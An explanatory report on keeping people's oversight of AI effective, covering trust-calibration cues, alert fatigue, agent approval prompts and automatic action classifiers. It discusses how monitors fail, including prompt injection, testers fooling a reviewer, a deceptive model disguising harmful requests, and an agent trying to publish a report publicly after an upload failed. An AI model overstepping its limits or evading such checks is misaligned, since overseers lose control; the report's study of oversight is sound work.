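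Participants answered before and after seeing the AI's advice, then learned the correct answer and rated their trust out of 10. In one condition, after a rating above 8, the AI's next recommendation came with a counter-explanation, a short passage that kept the AI's answer but gave one or two reasons it might be wrong. For example, the AI might diagnose acute laryngitis but add that pain in the right tonsil could also suggest tonsillitis.

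The counter-explanations helped in all three settings (doctors, laypeople, and laypeople with the overconfident AI). Srinivasan and Thomason measured the effect when trust was high and the participant's first answer differed from the AI's. Compared with people who got no counter-explanations, participants who got them over-relied on the AI 10–23% less, and their final decisions were 8–20% more accurate. The sum of over-reliance and under-reliance also fell by 19–36%, so participants had not simply become suspicious of every AI recommendation.

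Other participants saw a counter-explanation with every recommendation, regardless of how much they trusted the AI. They benefited less, and when their trust was high, those with the overconfident AI did worse than people who saw no counter-explanations. Srinivasan and Thomason suspect that people examine a counter-explanation less closely when one always appears, which would mean that alerts work partly because they are infrequent.

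A counter-explanation gives people new information as well as a reason to stop and think. To separate these effects, Srinivasan and Thomason tested a simple pause on laypeople using the well-calibrated AI. When trust was above 8, participants saw the recommendation and a request to consider it carefully, then had to wait ten seconds before deciding. This also reduced inappropriate reliance and improved accuracy. Because the pause gave no new information about the question, participants probably used the time to think, which makes this some of the better evidence that an intervention can improve attention itself. The study did not test the pause on doctors.

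Too little trust was also a problem. When doctors' trust was low, they rejected 68% of the AI's correct diagnoses, compared with 40% at other times. When trust was below 5, showing an argument for the AI's answer cut under-reliance by 13–31% across the three settings. But a ten-second message that the AI was "thinking" had little effect on laypeople with low trust.

The last experiment replaced the simulated AI with a real language model, Llama 3.1 8B. It gave 30 laypeople arguments for or against the model's answers, depending on how much they trusted it, and gave another 30 no arguments. At high trust, over-reliance was 42% with the arguments and 56% without. At low trust, under-reliance was 44% with the arguments and 65% without. Across high-trust and low-trust moments combined, 68% of final decisions were correct with the arguments and 58% without.

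These results are encouraging, but they come from single sessions with a median length of about 15 to 20 minutes. When Srinivasan and Thomason calculated a result for each participant, most conditions had fewer than ten people with enough high-trust or low-trust decisions to count. The interventions could also change how much people trusted the AI, so the high-trust moments in the two groups may not be fully comparable.

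The biggest obstacle to using this method at work is that it depends on people reporting their own trust. Asking for ratings doesn't seem to have changed how much the experiment's participants relied on the AI, since people who never gave ratings relied on it to a similar degree. But a claims officer who rates her trust forty times a day may soon click the same number every time. If she notices that a 9 brings a ten-second wait, she may start answering 8. The software can't easily replace her rating with its own estimate, because simple records of the AI's successes and failures predict trust poorly.

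High trust is also different from drift. Srinivasan and Thomason acknowledge that high trust may be reasonable when the AI is much better at the task than the person. An officer who trusts an excellent system would have to pause on case after case for no good reason.

### Cues triggered by behaviour

An alternative is to judge people's trust by what they do instead of what they say. Okamura and Yamada (2020), in *Adaptive trust calibration for human-AI collaboration*, tested "trust calibration cues", signals that prompt a person to reconsider how far to rely on a machine. Participants flew a simulated drone along a road and looked for potholes at a series of checkpoints. At each one, they could let the drone inspect the road or examine the image themselves.

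The drone's inspections were 90% accurate in good weather. After six checkpoints a thunderstorm began, and their accuracy fell to 50%, no better than chance. People who inspected the images themselves were still right about 86% of the time. An on-screen indicator showed the drone's reliability throughout.

Okamura and Yamada's rule for detecting over-trust compares the person's probability of success, P_man, with the machine's, P_auto. A person over-trusts the machine by choosing it when P_man > P_auto. The cue appeared when someone did this at the current checkpoint and at least one of the previous two, so a single lapse didn't trigger it.

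The analysis includes 116 of the 194 participants. The other 78 inspected too few checkpoints because they accidentally flew the drone far from the checkpoints and ran out of time. One group got no cue, and the others each got a red warning triangle, a falling tone, a cartoon drone with expressive eyes, or the written message "This choice might not be a good idea." The table shows the results during the storm. The last column gives the calculated accuracy of each group if the cue changed only how often people chose to inspect the road themselves, with their inspections 86% accurate and the drone's 50% accurate.

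| Cue | People | Chose to inspect | Correct | Expected from choices alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 28 | 22% | 60% | 58% |
| Warning triangle | 18 | 37% | 62% | 63% |
| Falling tone | 22 | 42% | 65% | 65% |
| Cartoon drone | 19 | 37% | 62% | 63% |
| Written message | 29 | 63% | 72% | 73% |

The group without a cue barely changed its behaviour, despite the thunder and the reliability indicator. Only the group given the written message did significantly more manual inspection than the group without a cue. The message group also became better at telling potholes from clear road (a sensitivity, or d′, of 0.92 compared with 0.38), although the differences in accuracy between the five groups were not statistically significant. Okamura and Yamada suggest that the message worked best because it mentioned the choice the person was making, while the other cues only signalled caution.

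The last two columns match closely, which suggests that the message got people to look more often but not more carefully. Looking more often was enough here because people who chose to inspect were shown the image and had to give an answer. It may not be enough in work such as claims processing, where an officer can open a file and approve the claim without reading it.

Detection was also easier in the experiment than it would be for an insurer, because Okamura and Yamada controlled the drone's reliability and didn't have to guess whether the person or the machine was better. An insurer would have to estimate how reliable each one is, and would send false alerts whenever it got the comparison wrong.

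In another paper that year, Okamura and Yamada (2020) again found that well-timed cues corrected trust better than a constant display of information, in both a visual search task and a real-time navigation task. In *Selectively Providing Reliance Calibration Cues With Reliance Prediction*, Fukuchi and Yamada (2023) tried to predict whether a cue would help before showing it. For each of 60 distorted images, participants had to type the characters themselves or hand the image to an AI. The cue was the AI's confidence in its answer. A model trained on 151 earlier participants predicted how likely the person was to hand over the image, with and without the cue. The software showed the cue if the model predicted that it would bring that likelihood sufficiently closer to the AI's chance of success.

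Suppose the AI has a 20% chance of reading an image correctly. If a person would have a 70% chance of handing the image to the AI without the cue and a 30% chance with it, the cue narrows the gap between their reliance and the AI's accuracy from 50 points to 10 and is worth showing. If those chances are 25% and 20%, the cue narrows the gap by only 5 points, and the software might leave it out. Showing fewer cues in this way had little effect on how well 52 new participants divided the work with the AI, whereas earlier participants made worse choices when they received fewer cues at random times. An insurer could therefore probably skip some of the alerts its detector would trigger without losing much, provided it could predict how its officers would respond.

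### Attention reminders in cars

Most cars that can steer and control their own speed on a highway already alert drivers who seem to have stopped paying attention. Mueller, Gershon and colleagues (2024; published in a journal in 2025) studied how drivers respond to these alerts over time in *Finding windows of opportunity*. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a US non-profit, and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology ran the study together. The 14 participants, who had no experience of such systems, each drove a Tesla Model 3 with Autopilot for a month.

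Autopilot used the turning force on the steering wheel as a measure of the driver's attention. When it detected no force for a while, it displayed a small icon and a message to turn the wheel slightly, with a flashing blue light. If the driver didn't respond, it turned the icon red and sounded one tone, then two. Finally, it sounded a continuous tone, slowed the car and locked the driver out of Autopilot for the rest of the trip.

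The drivers received 3,858 reminders in about 12,000 miles with Autopilot on, and 98% of them went no further than the first stage.

| Measure | Week 1 | Week 4 |
|---|---|---|
| First-stage reminders per 1,000 miles | 262 | 331 |
| Escalated reminders per 1,000 miles | 4.2 | 1.5 |
| Length of a first-stage reminder | 3.5 s | 3.1 s |
| Time to put a hand on the wheel | 2.8 s | 2.8 s |

Drivers learned to end the reminders sooner and let far fewer escalate. Lockouts fell from nine in the first week to one in the fourth, though 12 of the 16 involved the same driver. But drivers who had their hands off the wheel were no quicker to put one back, and by the fourth week they took their hands off again about a second sooner after the reminder stopped. In the seconds around first-stage reminders, the share of time drivers spent with no hands on the wheel rose by 33 percentage points over the month.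 The shares spent looking off the road and on things like phones and food each rose by 9 points. Mueller and colleagues conclude that drivers had learned how long they could safely ignore the system's requirements and used that time for other activities.

The signal was also a poor measure of attention. In about half of the first-stage reminders, the driver already had a hand on the wheel but wasn't turning it enough for the sensor to detect. Drivers also ended 126 reminders by using a knee or another part of the body instead of their hands. The reminders drew drivers' eyes away from the road, which they watched 77% of the time just before a first-stage reminder but only 56% during it, mostly because they looked at the display.

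The study had no comparison group without reminders, so it doesn't prove that the reminders made anyone more distracted. Growing familiarity with the car could explain much of the change. IIHS's *Drivers quickly learn to skirt limits set by partial automation systems* (2024) describes a related study of 29 people driving a Volvo with a similar system, in which two of the three groups were also more distracted in the second half of the month. Without reminders, the Tesla drivers might have looked away for longer. The results do show that drivers can respond to reminders more and more reliably while their attention, which the reminders are supposed to protect, gets worse.

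### Alert fatigue among clinicians

Doctors and nurses have worked with computer alerts for years. Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017), in *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, analysed about 1.3 million reminders and 326,000 drug warnings sent to 112 primary care clinicians in and around New York between 2010 and mid-2013. The reminders recommended care such as vaccines and cancer screening, and the drug warnings concerned allergies and dangerous combinations. The typical clinician accepted about 19% of the reminders and less than 1% of the drug warnings.

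For each additional reminder per patient visit, clinicians were 30% less likely to accept any given reminder. If this relationship is causal, adding reminders can reduce the total number accepted. Suppose a clinician gets three reminders per visit and accepts 20% of them, or 0.6 per visit. With five reminders, the acceptance rate would fall to 9.8%, and the clinician would accept about 0.5 per visit.

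A quarter of the reminders and a third of the drug warnings repeated an alert that the clinician had already received for the same patient that year. Acceptance of reminders was also 10% lower for each rise of five percentage points in the share of repeats. After dismissing a drug warning, clinicians dismissed 99.9% of its repeats.

Ancker and colleagues found little sign that clinicians simply get used to an alert. Only one of six newly introduced reminders, for flu vaccines, lost effect after an early peak, probably because patients seen late in the season had already been vaccinated. Six reminders is a small sample, and an earlier study they cite found that responses to alerts about clinical trials fell from about 50% to 35% over 36 weeks. Still, the results from Ancker and colleagues suggest that the number of uninformative alerts matters more than how long any one alert has been in use.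 The number of patients a clinician saw made no clear difference.

One explanation they mention is probability matching, the tendency to respond to a signal about as often as it is correct. If officers did this with the insurer's detector, which is right 37% of the time, they would take about 37% of their alerts seriously. Of the 8 drifting officers who get an alert, about 3 would act on it.

Newer studies mostly agree. *Analyzing the impact of pharmacogenomics-guided nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug alerts in clinical practice* examined gene-based warnings about common painkillers and found that clinicians were more likely to override each additional alert. They were more willing to accept one when more than 409 days had passed between prescriptions, so the paper suggests letting them silence it for a year. *Wearable Electronic Monitoring of Vital Signs in Hospitalised Adults* reviewed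 48 studies that examined alerts from patient monitors and found mainly negative effects in 30. In some cases, fatigue led nursing staff to deliberately disable or avoid alarms. Office workers might well try to switch off their own alerts, since Mitchell and colleagues note early evidence that people dislike systems that reduce over-reliance.

People can be right to dismiss an alert. According to *Computational Approaches to Penicillin Allergy De-labelling*, hospital prescribers override more than 90% of allergy warnings and consider most of those overrides appropriate. Acceptance rates therefore don't show whether people comply with the right alerts. An insurer would have the same problem if it judged its alerts by how many officers clicked "I will take more care".

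### Attention or only compliance

Across these settings, alerts mainly prompt people to do the specific thing requested, such as nudging the wheel for drivers or inspecting the road for drone pilots. Whether judgement improves depends largely on whether that action involves looking at the evidence. An officer can click a button that says "I am paying attention" without looking at the evidence, just as a driver can nudge the wheel without watching the road. A better alert would return one recently approved claim to the officer, without the AI's recommendation, and require her to decide it again from the file. She could still do this carelessly, but her carelessness would be visible when her answer disagreed with the evidence.

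The experiments with counter-explanations and pauses show that a well-timed intervention can also improve decisions, at least during a session. They don't show that people keep checking more carefully once the interventions stop, or that they retain their unaided skill. The month of Tesla driving gives some reason to doubt that a simple reminder's effect would last.

An insurer that wants to test whether alerts work on its own staff should hold back half of the alerts at random. It should then compare the two groups' hit rates over the following weeks, along with how many correct recommendations each group rejects. A before-and-after comparison would be misleading because alerts go to people whose results are unusually bad, and many of them will improve anyway. For example, an officer with a steady hit rate of 65% might catch only 9 of 20 seeded errors in an unlucky quarter, get an alert,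 and catch 13 of 20 in the next quarter, which is what she would be expected to catch without the alert.

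## Asking a person to approve an AI agent's actions

A confirmation requirement pauses the work until the operator answers, whereas an alert prompts her to check more carefully but lets the work continue even if she doesn't. The pause matters more with AI agents, because an agent can delete files, send emails or spend money before anyone has read its output.

Suppose the insurer's agent has finished assessing a burst-pipe claim and wants to pay the claimant. An approval request typically goes through five steps:

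1. The agent proposes an action, such as "make payment", with its details: the claim number, £1,840 and a bank account.
2. Software applies a rule to the proposal and runs it, blocks it or pauses it.
3. If the software pauses it, the claims officer sees a description of the action.
4. She approves or rejects it. Some products also let her edit it.
5. The agent carries out the action, or learns that she refused and looks for another way.

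The officer can judge the payment only by what is in the description. If it gives only the amount and the account number, she may approve the payment without learning that the claimant's bank details changed yesterday. *AGENTSEC04-BP02 Human-in-the-loop for critical decisions*, guidance from Amazon's cloud-computing business, AWS, warns that showing reviewers only the proposed action turns review into a formality. It recommends also showing them the agent's reasoning, its data sources and the possible consequences, with the key factors made prominent. If nobody answers in time, the software should normally block the action.

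Many products add a button that approves future actions along with the current one. According to OpenAI's *Managing app permissions in ChatGPT*, an approval card can offer "Always allow" alongside "Allow once". An officer who pressed such a button for a payment would also be approving later payments without seeing them. OpenAI doesn't offer "Always allow" to members of organisation-managed workspaces, or for actions that need additional safety review. AWS accepts standing approvals for routine operations but would limit each one to a specific command or resource and make it revocable.

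### Confirming an action or taking it over

Amazon's service for building agents, Bedrock Agents, gives developers two ways to involve a person. AWS's *Implement human-in-the-loop confirmation with Amazon Bedrock Agents* uses the example of an employee who asks an HR agent for three days off to illustrate both.

With "user confirmation", the employee sees the request and two buttons, Confirm and Reject. If she confirms, the agent submits it. With "return of control", the agent prepares the request and passes the details to the company's own application, which displays them in a form. The employee notices that her leave starts on a Sunday, corrects the date and submits the form herself.

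Return of control needs more programming, and it moves some responsibility from the agent to the company's application. For example, the agent may have checked the three days against the employee's balance of five. If she then changes the 3 to 100, only the application can stop her.

An editable form shows the operator each detail and lets her fix a small mistake without rejecting the whole request. That seems likely to help in a claims office, where the right decision is often to approve a payment but change the amount. But AWS gives no figures on whether people catch more mistakes this way, and someone in a hurry can submit a form without reading it.

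### What current products ask about

The table shows what several agent products do without asking, as of late 2026.

| Product and setting | Runs without asking | What happens to other actions |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, manual mode | Reading project files, read-only commands | The user decides |
| Claude Code, auto mode | Reading files, editing files in the project | A second AI model decides |
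| Codex, default setting | Work inside a restricted area of the computer | The user decides |
| ChatGPT apps, "Allow low-risk actions" | Low-risk actions | The user decides, or ChatGPT refuses |
| ChatGPT Wallet | No purchases | The user approves each purchase |
| Muse | Actions that a separate program allows | The program blocks them or asks the user |
| Amazon Bedrock Agents | Actions the developer has left open | The user confirms or edits them |

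Claude Code and Codex are coding agents from the AI companies Anthropic and OpenAI. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026), Claude Code used to request approval by default for every file write and every shell command (a typed instruction to the computer's operating system). Codex works freely inside a "sandbox", an area with limited access to files and the network, and asks when it needs to go further. Users can also send many of these requests to a reviewer agent, according to OpenAI's documentation. The software company Salesforce offers a stricter option in its own coding agent, an "Ask every time" mode that pauses even before the agent reads a file, according to its *Permissions and Safety*.

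Consumer agents have stricter safeguards for spending money. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Wallet* (2026) promises that every purchase by an agent will go through a security check and that the card details will be hidden from the agent. *OpenAI rolls out ChatGPT Wallet to let Dots AI agents make purchases* (Steele, 2026) reports that the user reviews the items and the total, selects a card and approves the purchase with a fingerprint or face scan. On 2 December OpenAI extended the feature from Pro to Plus subscribers in the US (Ortiz, *Dots opens up*, 2026).

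Meta's agent, Muse, similarly needs separate approval for each purchase, even if the user has already connected the shop and saved a payment method, according to GeekRadar's *Meta launches Muse in the UK* (2026). Muse also needs approval before sending mail, as PPC Land's *Meta puts an AI agent that buys things inside WhatsApp* notes. A separate program called Sentinel controls the agent's internet access and decides whether to allow an action, block it or ask the user, according to Axios' *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent* (2026).

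These differences probably depend largely on how often each product would need approval. Most people buy a few things a week, so a fingerprint for each purchase is a small burden. A developer may get hundreds of requests a day. Approving purchases could become similarly burdensome if agents start buying groceries, train tickets and software subscriptions, and Steele reports that OpenAI expects users to delegate more over time.

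### How an automatic check decides

Claude Code now starts in auto mode by default. In that mode, Anthropic's software first applies any rules the user has set. It then lets the agent read files and edit those in the project. Most other actions go to a classifier, a second AI model that approves or blocks them.

According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, the classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's commands, but not the agent's explanations or the contents of files and web pages the agent has read. Withholding the explanations stops the agent from leading the classifier to a bad decision, and withholding the contents protects the classifier against prompt injection, an attack in which someone hides instructions in a file or web page to hijack the agent.

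If a user asks the agent to "clean up old branches" (separate versions of the code), the classifier blocks it from deleting branches on a shared server, because the user may have meant only those on her own machine. A user can override many blocks, but only by naming the specific action, which is a higher standard than clicking "Approve". In the documentation's example, "you can force-push" isn't enough permission to overwrite a branch's history, because the user hasn't named the branch.

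When the classifier blocks an action, the agent receives a reason and usually tries something safer. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, the software goes back to asking the user for approval.

*Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes OpenAI's equivalent for Codex, which uses a separate reviewer because the main agent is under pressure to finish the task and may treat an approval step as one more obstacle.

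Guidance from Amazon Web Services (AWS) conflicts with both designs. AWS argues that a language model exposed to the same untrusted content as the request shouldn't make the final decision on how risky the request is, because an attacker could manipulate it into rating a dangerous action as safe. AWS recommends fixed rules, with a language model's assessment as an optional addition. Anthropic's classifier avoids part of this problem by not reading the untrusted content, but that leaves it with less information. If an agent tries to cancel "job abc123" and the user never mentioned that name, the classifier can't determine whether the agent looked it up or made it up.

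### Anthropic's test with 1,053 people

To find out whether the classifier was safer than a person, Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor for what it described as a coding study. They used Claude Code in a test environment and approved or rejected its requests. Partway through each session, the software replaced the text of one request with a clearly dangerous command. Approving it did no harm, because only the text had changed. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what.

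Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that 143 testers (13.6%) rejected the command. The automatic check blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands (89%). Anthropic also reports how many commands only the check stopped and how many only the person stopped. The numbers that both stopped and that neither stopped can be worked out by subtraction.

| | Check blocked it | Check allowed it | Total |
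|---|---|---|---|
| Tester rejected it | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The table also shows that adding these testers' review to the check would have helped little. They caught only 6 of the 116 dangerous commands that the check missed, or about 5%. Requiring approval from both the check and the testers would have raised the share of dangerous commands stopped from 89.0% to 89.6%.

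The testers' hit rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests, while the check's stayed flat. This pattern is consistent with approval fatigue, but each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the two figures come from different people. Anthropic doesn't say whether it chose at random when each tester saw the command. If the timing wasn't random, some of the decline could be due to differences between the groups. For example, the later group may have included more testers who approved everything quickly from the start.

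The setting probably affected the hit rate too. A developer whose own database is at risk has more reason to read a command than a tester in an environment built for a study, and knows better which commands look out of place. But people who know they are being evaluated may take more care than usual. Dangerous commands are also much rarer in real work than one per session, and rare targets are harder to spot, as they are for airport screeners. It's hard to say whether the true figure for working developers is higher or lower than 13.6%, but it would have to be several times higher to rival the check.

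The test may also have overstated how well the check works. It used clearly dangerous commands that an experimenter inserted into sessions, whereas the mistakes agents make by themselves tend to look like reasonable steps taken too far. In an earlier test, Anthropic gave the classifier 52 such mistakes from its own employees' sessions, and it missed 17% of them. With so few examples, the 95% range is roughly 9–30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly treated the action as approved by the user. One user had asked the agent to "clean up the PR", a proposed code change, and the classifier treated this as permission to overwrite the code's history.

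### What a 97% approval rate means

In ordinary use, people approve 97% of Claude Code's permission requests. Anthropic takes this as a sign that many users are clicking without reading. But careful reviewers would also have a high approval rate if nearly all the requests were safe.

OpenAI's automatic reviewer approves about 99% of requests, which Trębacz and colleagues present as a sign that it is practical to use. But a high approval rate can't be evidence of good judgement in software if it is evidence of carelessness in people. Planting errors for reviewers to catch can distinguish carelessness from good judgement, so the experiment with testers is much better evidence than the approval rate.

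Anthropic contrasts the 97% with how users respond when Claude Code presents a whole plan before starting work. Users reject 39% of these plans. Anthropic infers that people look harder at some kinds of request than others. This is probably true, but plans differ from commands in several other ways.

A plan gives the user more to object to than a single command does. Suppose the user has a 3% chance of objecting to each step, the same as for a single command, and rejects the plan if they object to any step. They would then reject a 16-step plan 39% of the time (1 − 0.97¹⁶), without scrutinising any step more closely. Real plans vary in length and their steps aren't independent, so the match with the observed rate is a coincidence, but the calculation shows that format alone could produce a large gap in rejection rates.

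Rejection also means something different for plans. The button for turning one down reads "No, keep planning", and the user then tells Claude what to change. Someone who likes the plan but wants one more feature would presumably press it, so much of the 39% may be ordinary editing rather than the detection of mistakes. Plans do have an advantage, because a user can compare a plan with what she wanted, whereas judging a shell command takes technical knowledge she may lack. Anthropic's usage data can't show whether she catches seeded errors more often in plans than in commands.

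### Catch rates and false blocks

An automatic check's hit rate, like an operator's, means little unless we also know what share of safe actions it blocks. The two stages of Anthropic's classifier show this trade-off clearly. A fast filter, which errs towards blocking, checks every action that reaches the classifier. A slower stage then reasons about the flagged actions.

Anthropic measured false blocks on 10,000 real actions and misses on the 52 real mistakes. The filter alone blocked 8.5% of safe actions and missed 6.6% of the mistakes. With the second stage, false blocks fell to 0.4% but misses rose to 17%.

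The table applies these rates to 10,000 hypothetical requests, 10 of them dangerous. The last row combines the testers' hit rate with the 3% rate at which users reject requests in ordinary work.

| Reviewer | Dangerous actions stopped | Safe actions stopped |
|---|---|---|
| Fast filter alone | 9.3 of 10 | 849 |
| Both stages | 8.3 of 10 | 40 |
| Person | 1.4 of 10 | up to 299 |

Adding the second stage lets through one more dangerous action and avoids about 800 interruptions. Most developers would accept that trade-off, but a bank protecting its payment system might not.

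The person's row is the least certain. Anthropic gives no false-block rate for its testers, and many of the rejections in ordinary work may come from users who changed their minds. But even if every rejection was justified, the person would still miss most of the dangerous commands, so counting false blocks doesn't make manual approval the better option in this comparison. False blocks would matter more if the newer check that reached 89% were much stricter than the one Anthropic measured earlier, but Anthropic hasn't published a false-block rate for the newer check.

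Anthropic also compared real sessions from between May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. A model graded each session for serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, such as deleting rows from a live database. It found such harm in 6.3% of sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. The comparison is closer to real work than the experiment, but users chose their own mode, and those who chose auto mode may have had different tasks. The percentages also depend on what the safety systems flag. If they flag an auto mode session because the check blocked something harmful, that session counts as harmless and lowers auto mode's rate.

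### The case for replacing routine approvals

Hardly anyone carefully reviews every command, though doing so may be better than an automatic check. By June 2026, 62% of Claude Code users had at some point switched off permission requests or told the software not to ask again about shell commands, and 25% of interactive sessions started with the requests off. Among active command-line users, 5% had a rule that approves any shell command. A further 43% had a rule such as one approving anything that starts with "python", which in effect approves nearly everything because Python can run almost any program. Trębacz and colleagues found that a sizable minority of OpenAI's staff had written the same "python" rule.

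For these users, an automatic check adds protection where there was almost none. It also interrupts them far less often. In OpenAI's example of 10,000 actions by Codex, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox and 720 needed approval. The reviewer agent approved 713 and refused 7. After four of the refusals, Codex found a safer way to continue, so it had to ask the user only three times.

Software doesn't get tired, and its makers can test and improve it. Apollo Research, an AI safety company, tested Anthropic's check with synthetic attacks, and Anthropic then gave the classifier more information, such as whether a code repository is public. The share of attacks it missed fell from 12% to 7%. In a separate set that Anthropic had never seen, the improved classifier caught about half of the attacks it had previously missed, so the improvement wasn't limited to examples Anthropic had studied.

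Anthropic also reports that none of 720 attempted prompt injections succeeded against three of its models in auto mode. That is weaker evidence for the check, because only 0.09% of the attacks succeeded against its latest models without it. Anthropic's internal examples are more persuasive. In one, Claude failed to upload a report to an internal drive and tried to publish it on a public website instead. The check blocked the attempt and asked the user what to do. An employee who had already approved dozens of requests that day might well have approved this one too.

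Anthropic and OpenAI sell these agents, which are more useful when they can work for hours without stopping, so both companies gain if customers accept automatic checks. But they are fairly open about the limits of these checks. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves, and says auto mode is arguably a step backwards for someone who already checks each action carefully. OpenAI's testers misled its automatic reviewer into approving commands. Trębacz and colleagues also warn that the reviewer wouldn't stop a model that was strategically hiding its intentions, because such a model could make a harmful request look harmless.

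### The case for redesigning the person's role

Mitchell and colleagues would interpret the 13.6% differently. They argue that people oversee agents badly because companies have built the agents around the software's needs and left the overseer to keep up. On this view, Anthropic tested a person in a badly designed job, so the result is weak evidence of what a person could do in a better one.

Part of the problem is that the user wants the agent to finish her task but also has to check its actions, and each rejection delays her own work. Mitchell and colleagues propose giving oversight to someone who doesn't benefit from approving the output, and removing targets that reward volume. In the claims office, the officer who approves the agent's payments would not be the one whose bonus depends on closing claims.

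Another proposal is to change what the overseer sees. An agent could complete a logical unit of work and then present all the changes together, instead of asking about each step out of context. If the overseer's attention is limited, making fewer, larger decisions should leave more attention for each. When the stakes are high, the software might also ask the overseer, for example, what evidence would change their mind.

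Their most distinctive argument is that careless approvals can distort training. Companies use people's approvals as a signal of success when they improve their models. If tired users approve whatever reads smoothly, training rewards confident summaries and plans that are easy to skim, which makes the next round of approvals even less careful. An agent might also learn which failures its overseer tends to miss. Replacing approval prompts with an automatic check doesn't clearly solve this, since a model can learn to satisfy a classifier too.

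Mitchell and colleagues respond to the objection that people will adapt to agents as they adapted to search engines. They argue that a search engine returns results for the user to evaluate, while an agent takes actions that the user has to authorise, often while a plan is still running. They also doubt that people have time to adapt, because agents' abilities are growing so quickly.

There is some evidence that people change how they supervise agents as they gain experience. Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026), a group of more than 100 contributors to an international report on AI safety, cite Anthropic's data showing that experienced users approve more actions automatically but also interrupt the agent more often. These users seem to move from checking every step to watching and stepping in. This is encouraging, but the number of interruptions doesn't show whether people interrupt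 at the right moments.

Nobody has tested redesign against an automatic check, which weakens the case for it. Mitchell and colleagues list plausible measures but report no experiment in which those measures raised the hit rate of people supervising agents. The automatic checks do have measured results, though mostly from their makers.

### Where the two sides disagree

The two positions overlap. Mitchell and colleagues include automated checks in their list, as a supplement for anything that doesn't require judgement, and Anthropic still recommends human review when the stakes are high. Both would stop asking a person to approve hundreds of routine commands.

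They disagree about who should decide whether to allow an action that is generally harmless but may not be what the user wanted. Anthropic lets the classifier decide by default, and its documentation says that auto mode also encourages Claude to keep working rather than stop to ask clarifying questions. Mitchell and colleagues would keep a person involved in such decisions. Anthropic's own analysis gives them some support, because the classifier's most common error is misjudging what the user consented to, and the user is a better judge of what she meant than any classifier.

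For routine commands, the evidence favours the automatic check. Human approval stops only one dangerous command in seven, and perhaps one in twenty late in a session, so it gives people little protection and probably little practice in judgement. But the evidence covers only how well harmful actions are stopped, not whether people who rely on the automatic check stay able to supervise an agent. They will see fewer requests, and those that still reach them will tend to be the ones the software couldn't settle. Bainbridge described the same irony in the automation of industrial controls.

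An insurer could accordingly have software check that the bank account matches the policy and that the payment is within the limit, which it will do as reliably on the hundredth claim as on the first. A claims officer would then decide whether the claimant's story is believable. To find out whether she adds anything, the insurer should test her on mistakes that the software misses, since those are the only ones left for her to catch. In Anthropic's study, people caught 5% of the dangerous commands that the software missed. If a better-designed review had caught half of them, people and software together would have stopped about 94% of all dangerous commands, compared with 89% for the software alone.

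## Choosing which actions need confirmation

An insurer that leaves routine commands to software still has to decide which of the agent's actions the claims officer will be asked to approve. A morning of harmless requests can cause approval fatigue and leave her less able to spot a dangerous one that follows. Sending her more requests is therefore not necessarily safer, even though each one is another chance to catch a mistake.

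People also switch off approval requests when they get too many, as many Claude Code users have done. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports of trouble with agents and files, in 80 of which the user had let the agent act without asking. Most products do little to prevent this. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem* (Wang, Li and Tian, 2026) surveyed 21 agent products in April 2026. Fifteen asked for approval while the agent worked, but none used the risk-adaptive screening that researchers have proposed.

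### A model of limited attention

Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, describes a reviewer who tires with a short formula:

r(l) = max(r_min, 1 − s × max(0, l − C))

- r(l) is the reviewer's reliability, meaning the chance that she catches a dangerous action when she sees one.
- l is the number of requests she has already reviewed.
- C is her capacity, the number of requests she can review before her reliability starts to fall.
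- s is how much reliability she loses with each further request.
- r_min is the lowest her reliability can go.

Suppose the agent proposes 200 actions in a day, and 10 dangerous ones are spread evenly among them. The officer has a capacity of 25 requests. After that, her reliability falls by two percentage points per request (s = 0.02) until it reaches its minimum of 20% (r_min = 0.2) at her 66th request. If she reviews all 200, her reliability averages 38% and she catches about 3.8 of the 10 dangerous actions.

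Now suppose software sends her only 40 actions, including 8 of the dangerous ones. Her reliability averages 95%, so she catches about 7.6. She never sees the other two dangerous actions, but she still catches twice as many as before.

The software has to be reasonably good at choosing which actions she reviews. If the 40 it chooses include only 4 of the dangerous ones, she catches 3.8, the same as if she had reviewed everything. The table shows this break-even point for queues of different lengths.

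| Actions she reviews | Average reliability | Dangerous actions in a random selection | Dangerous actions needed to match reviewing all 200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 100% | 1 | 3.8 |
| 40 | 95% | 2 | 4.0 |
| 60 | 80% | 3 | 4.8 |
| 100 | 56% | 5 | 6.8 |
| 200 | 38% | 10 | 10 |

If requests are selected at random, the queue reaches the break-even point only when it includes all of them. In this model, fatigue makes a longer queue less safe only if the added requests are much less likely to be dangerous than the ones already in it. An insurer with no idea which actions are risky should therefore have the officer review as many as she can.

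### Turan's simulation

Turan applied the formula to 125 actions by coding agents, chosen to include many hard cases. Turan labelled 42 of them safe, 52 in need of approval and 31 so dangerous that the software should block them. Fixed rules scored the clear cases for risk, and a language model scored the rest from 0 to 100. Actions that scored above a threshold went to a simulated reviewer who tired according to the formula, with the same slope and minimum as in the example above.

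| Reviewer's capacity | Best share of actions to send | Dangerous actions let through at that share | Let through if the reviewer sees everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

Sending every action for confirmation was worse than the best setting at all three capacities. But sending 64–72% of actions is a poor target for a real workplace, because two-thirds of the actions in this set were dangerous. If only one action in twenty were dangerous, the best share to send would probably be much lower.

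The order of the actions may also have affected the results. If the dangerous actions had been spread evenly through the list, a reviewer with a capacity of 25 who saw everything would, according to the formula, have let through about 51% of them, not 57%. The dangerous actions probably came later than average, which makes reviewing everything look somewhat worse than it should.

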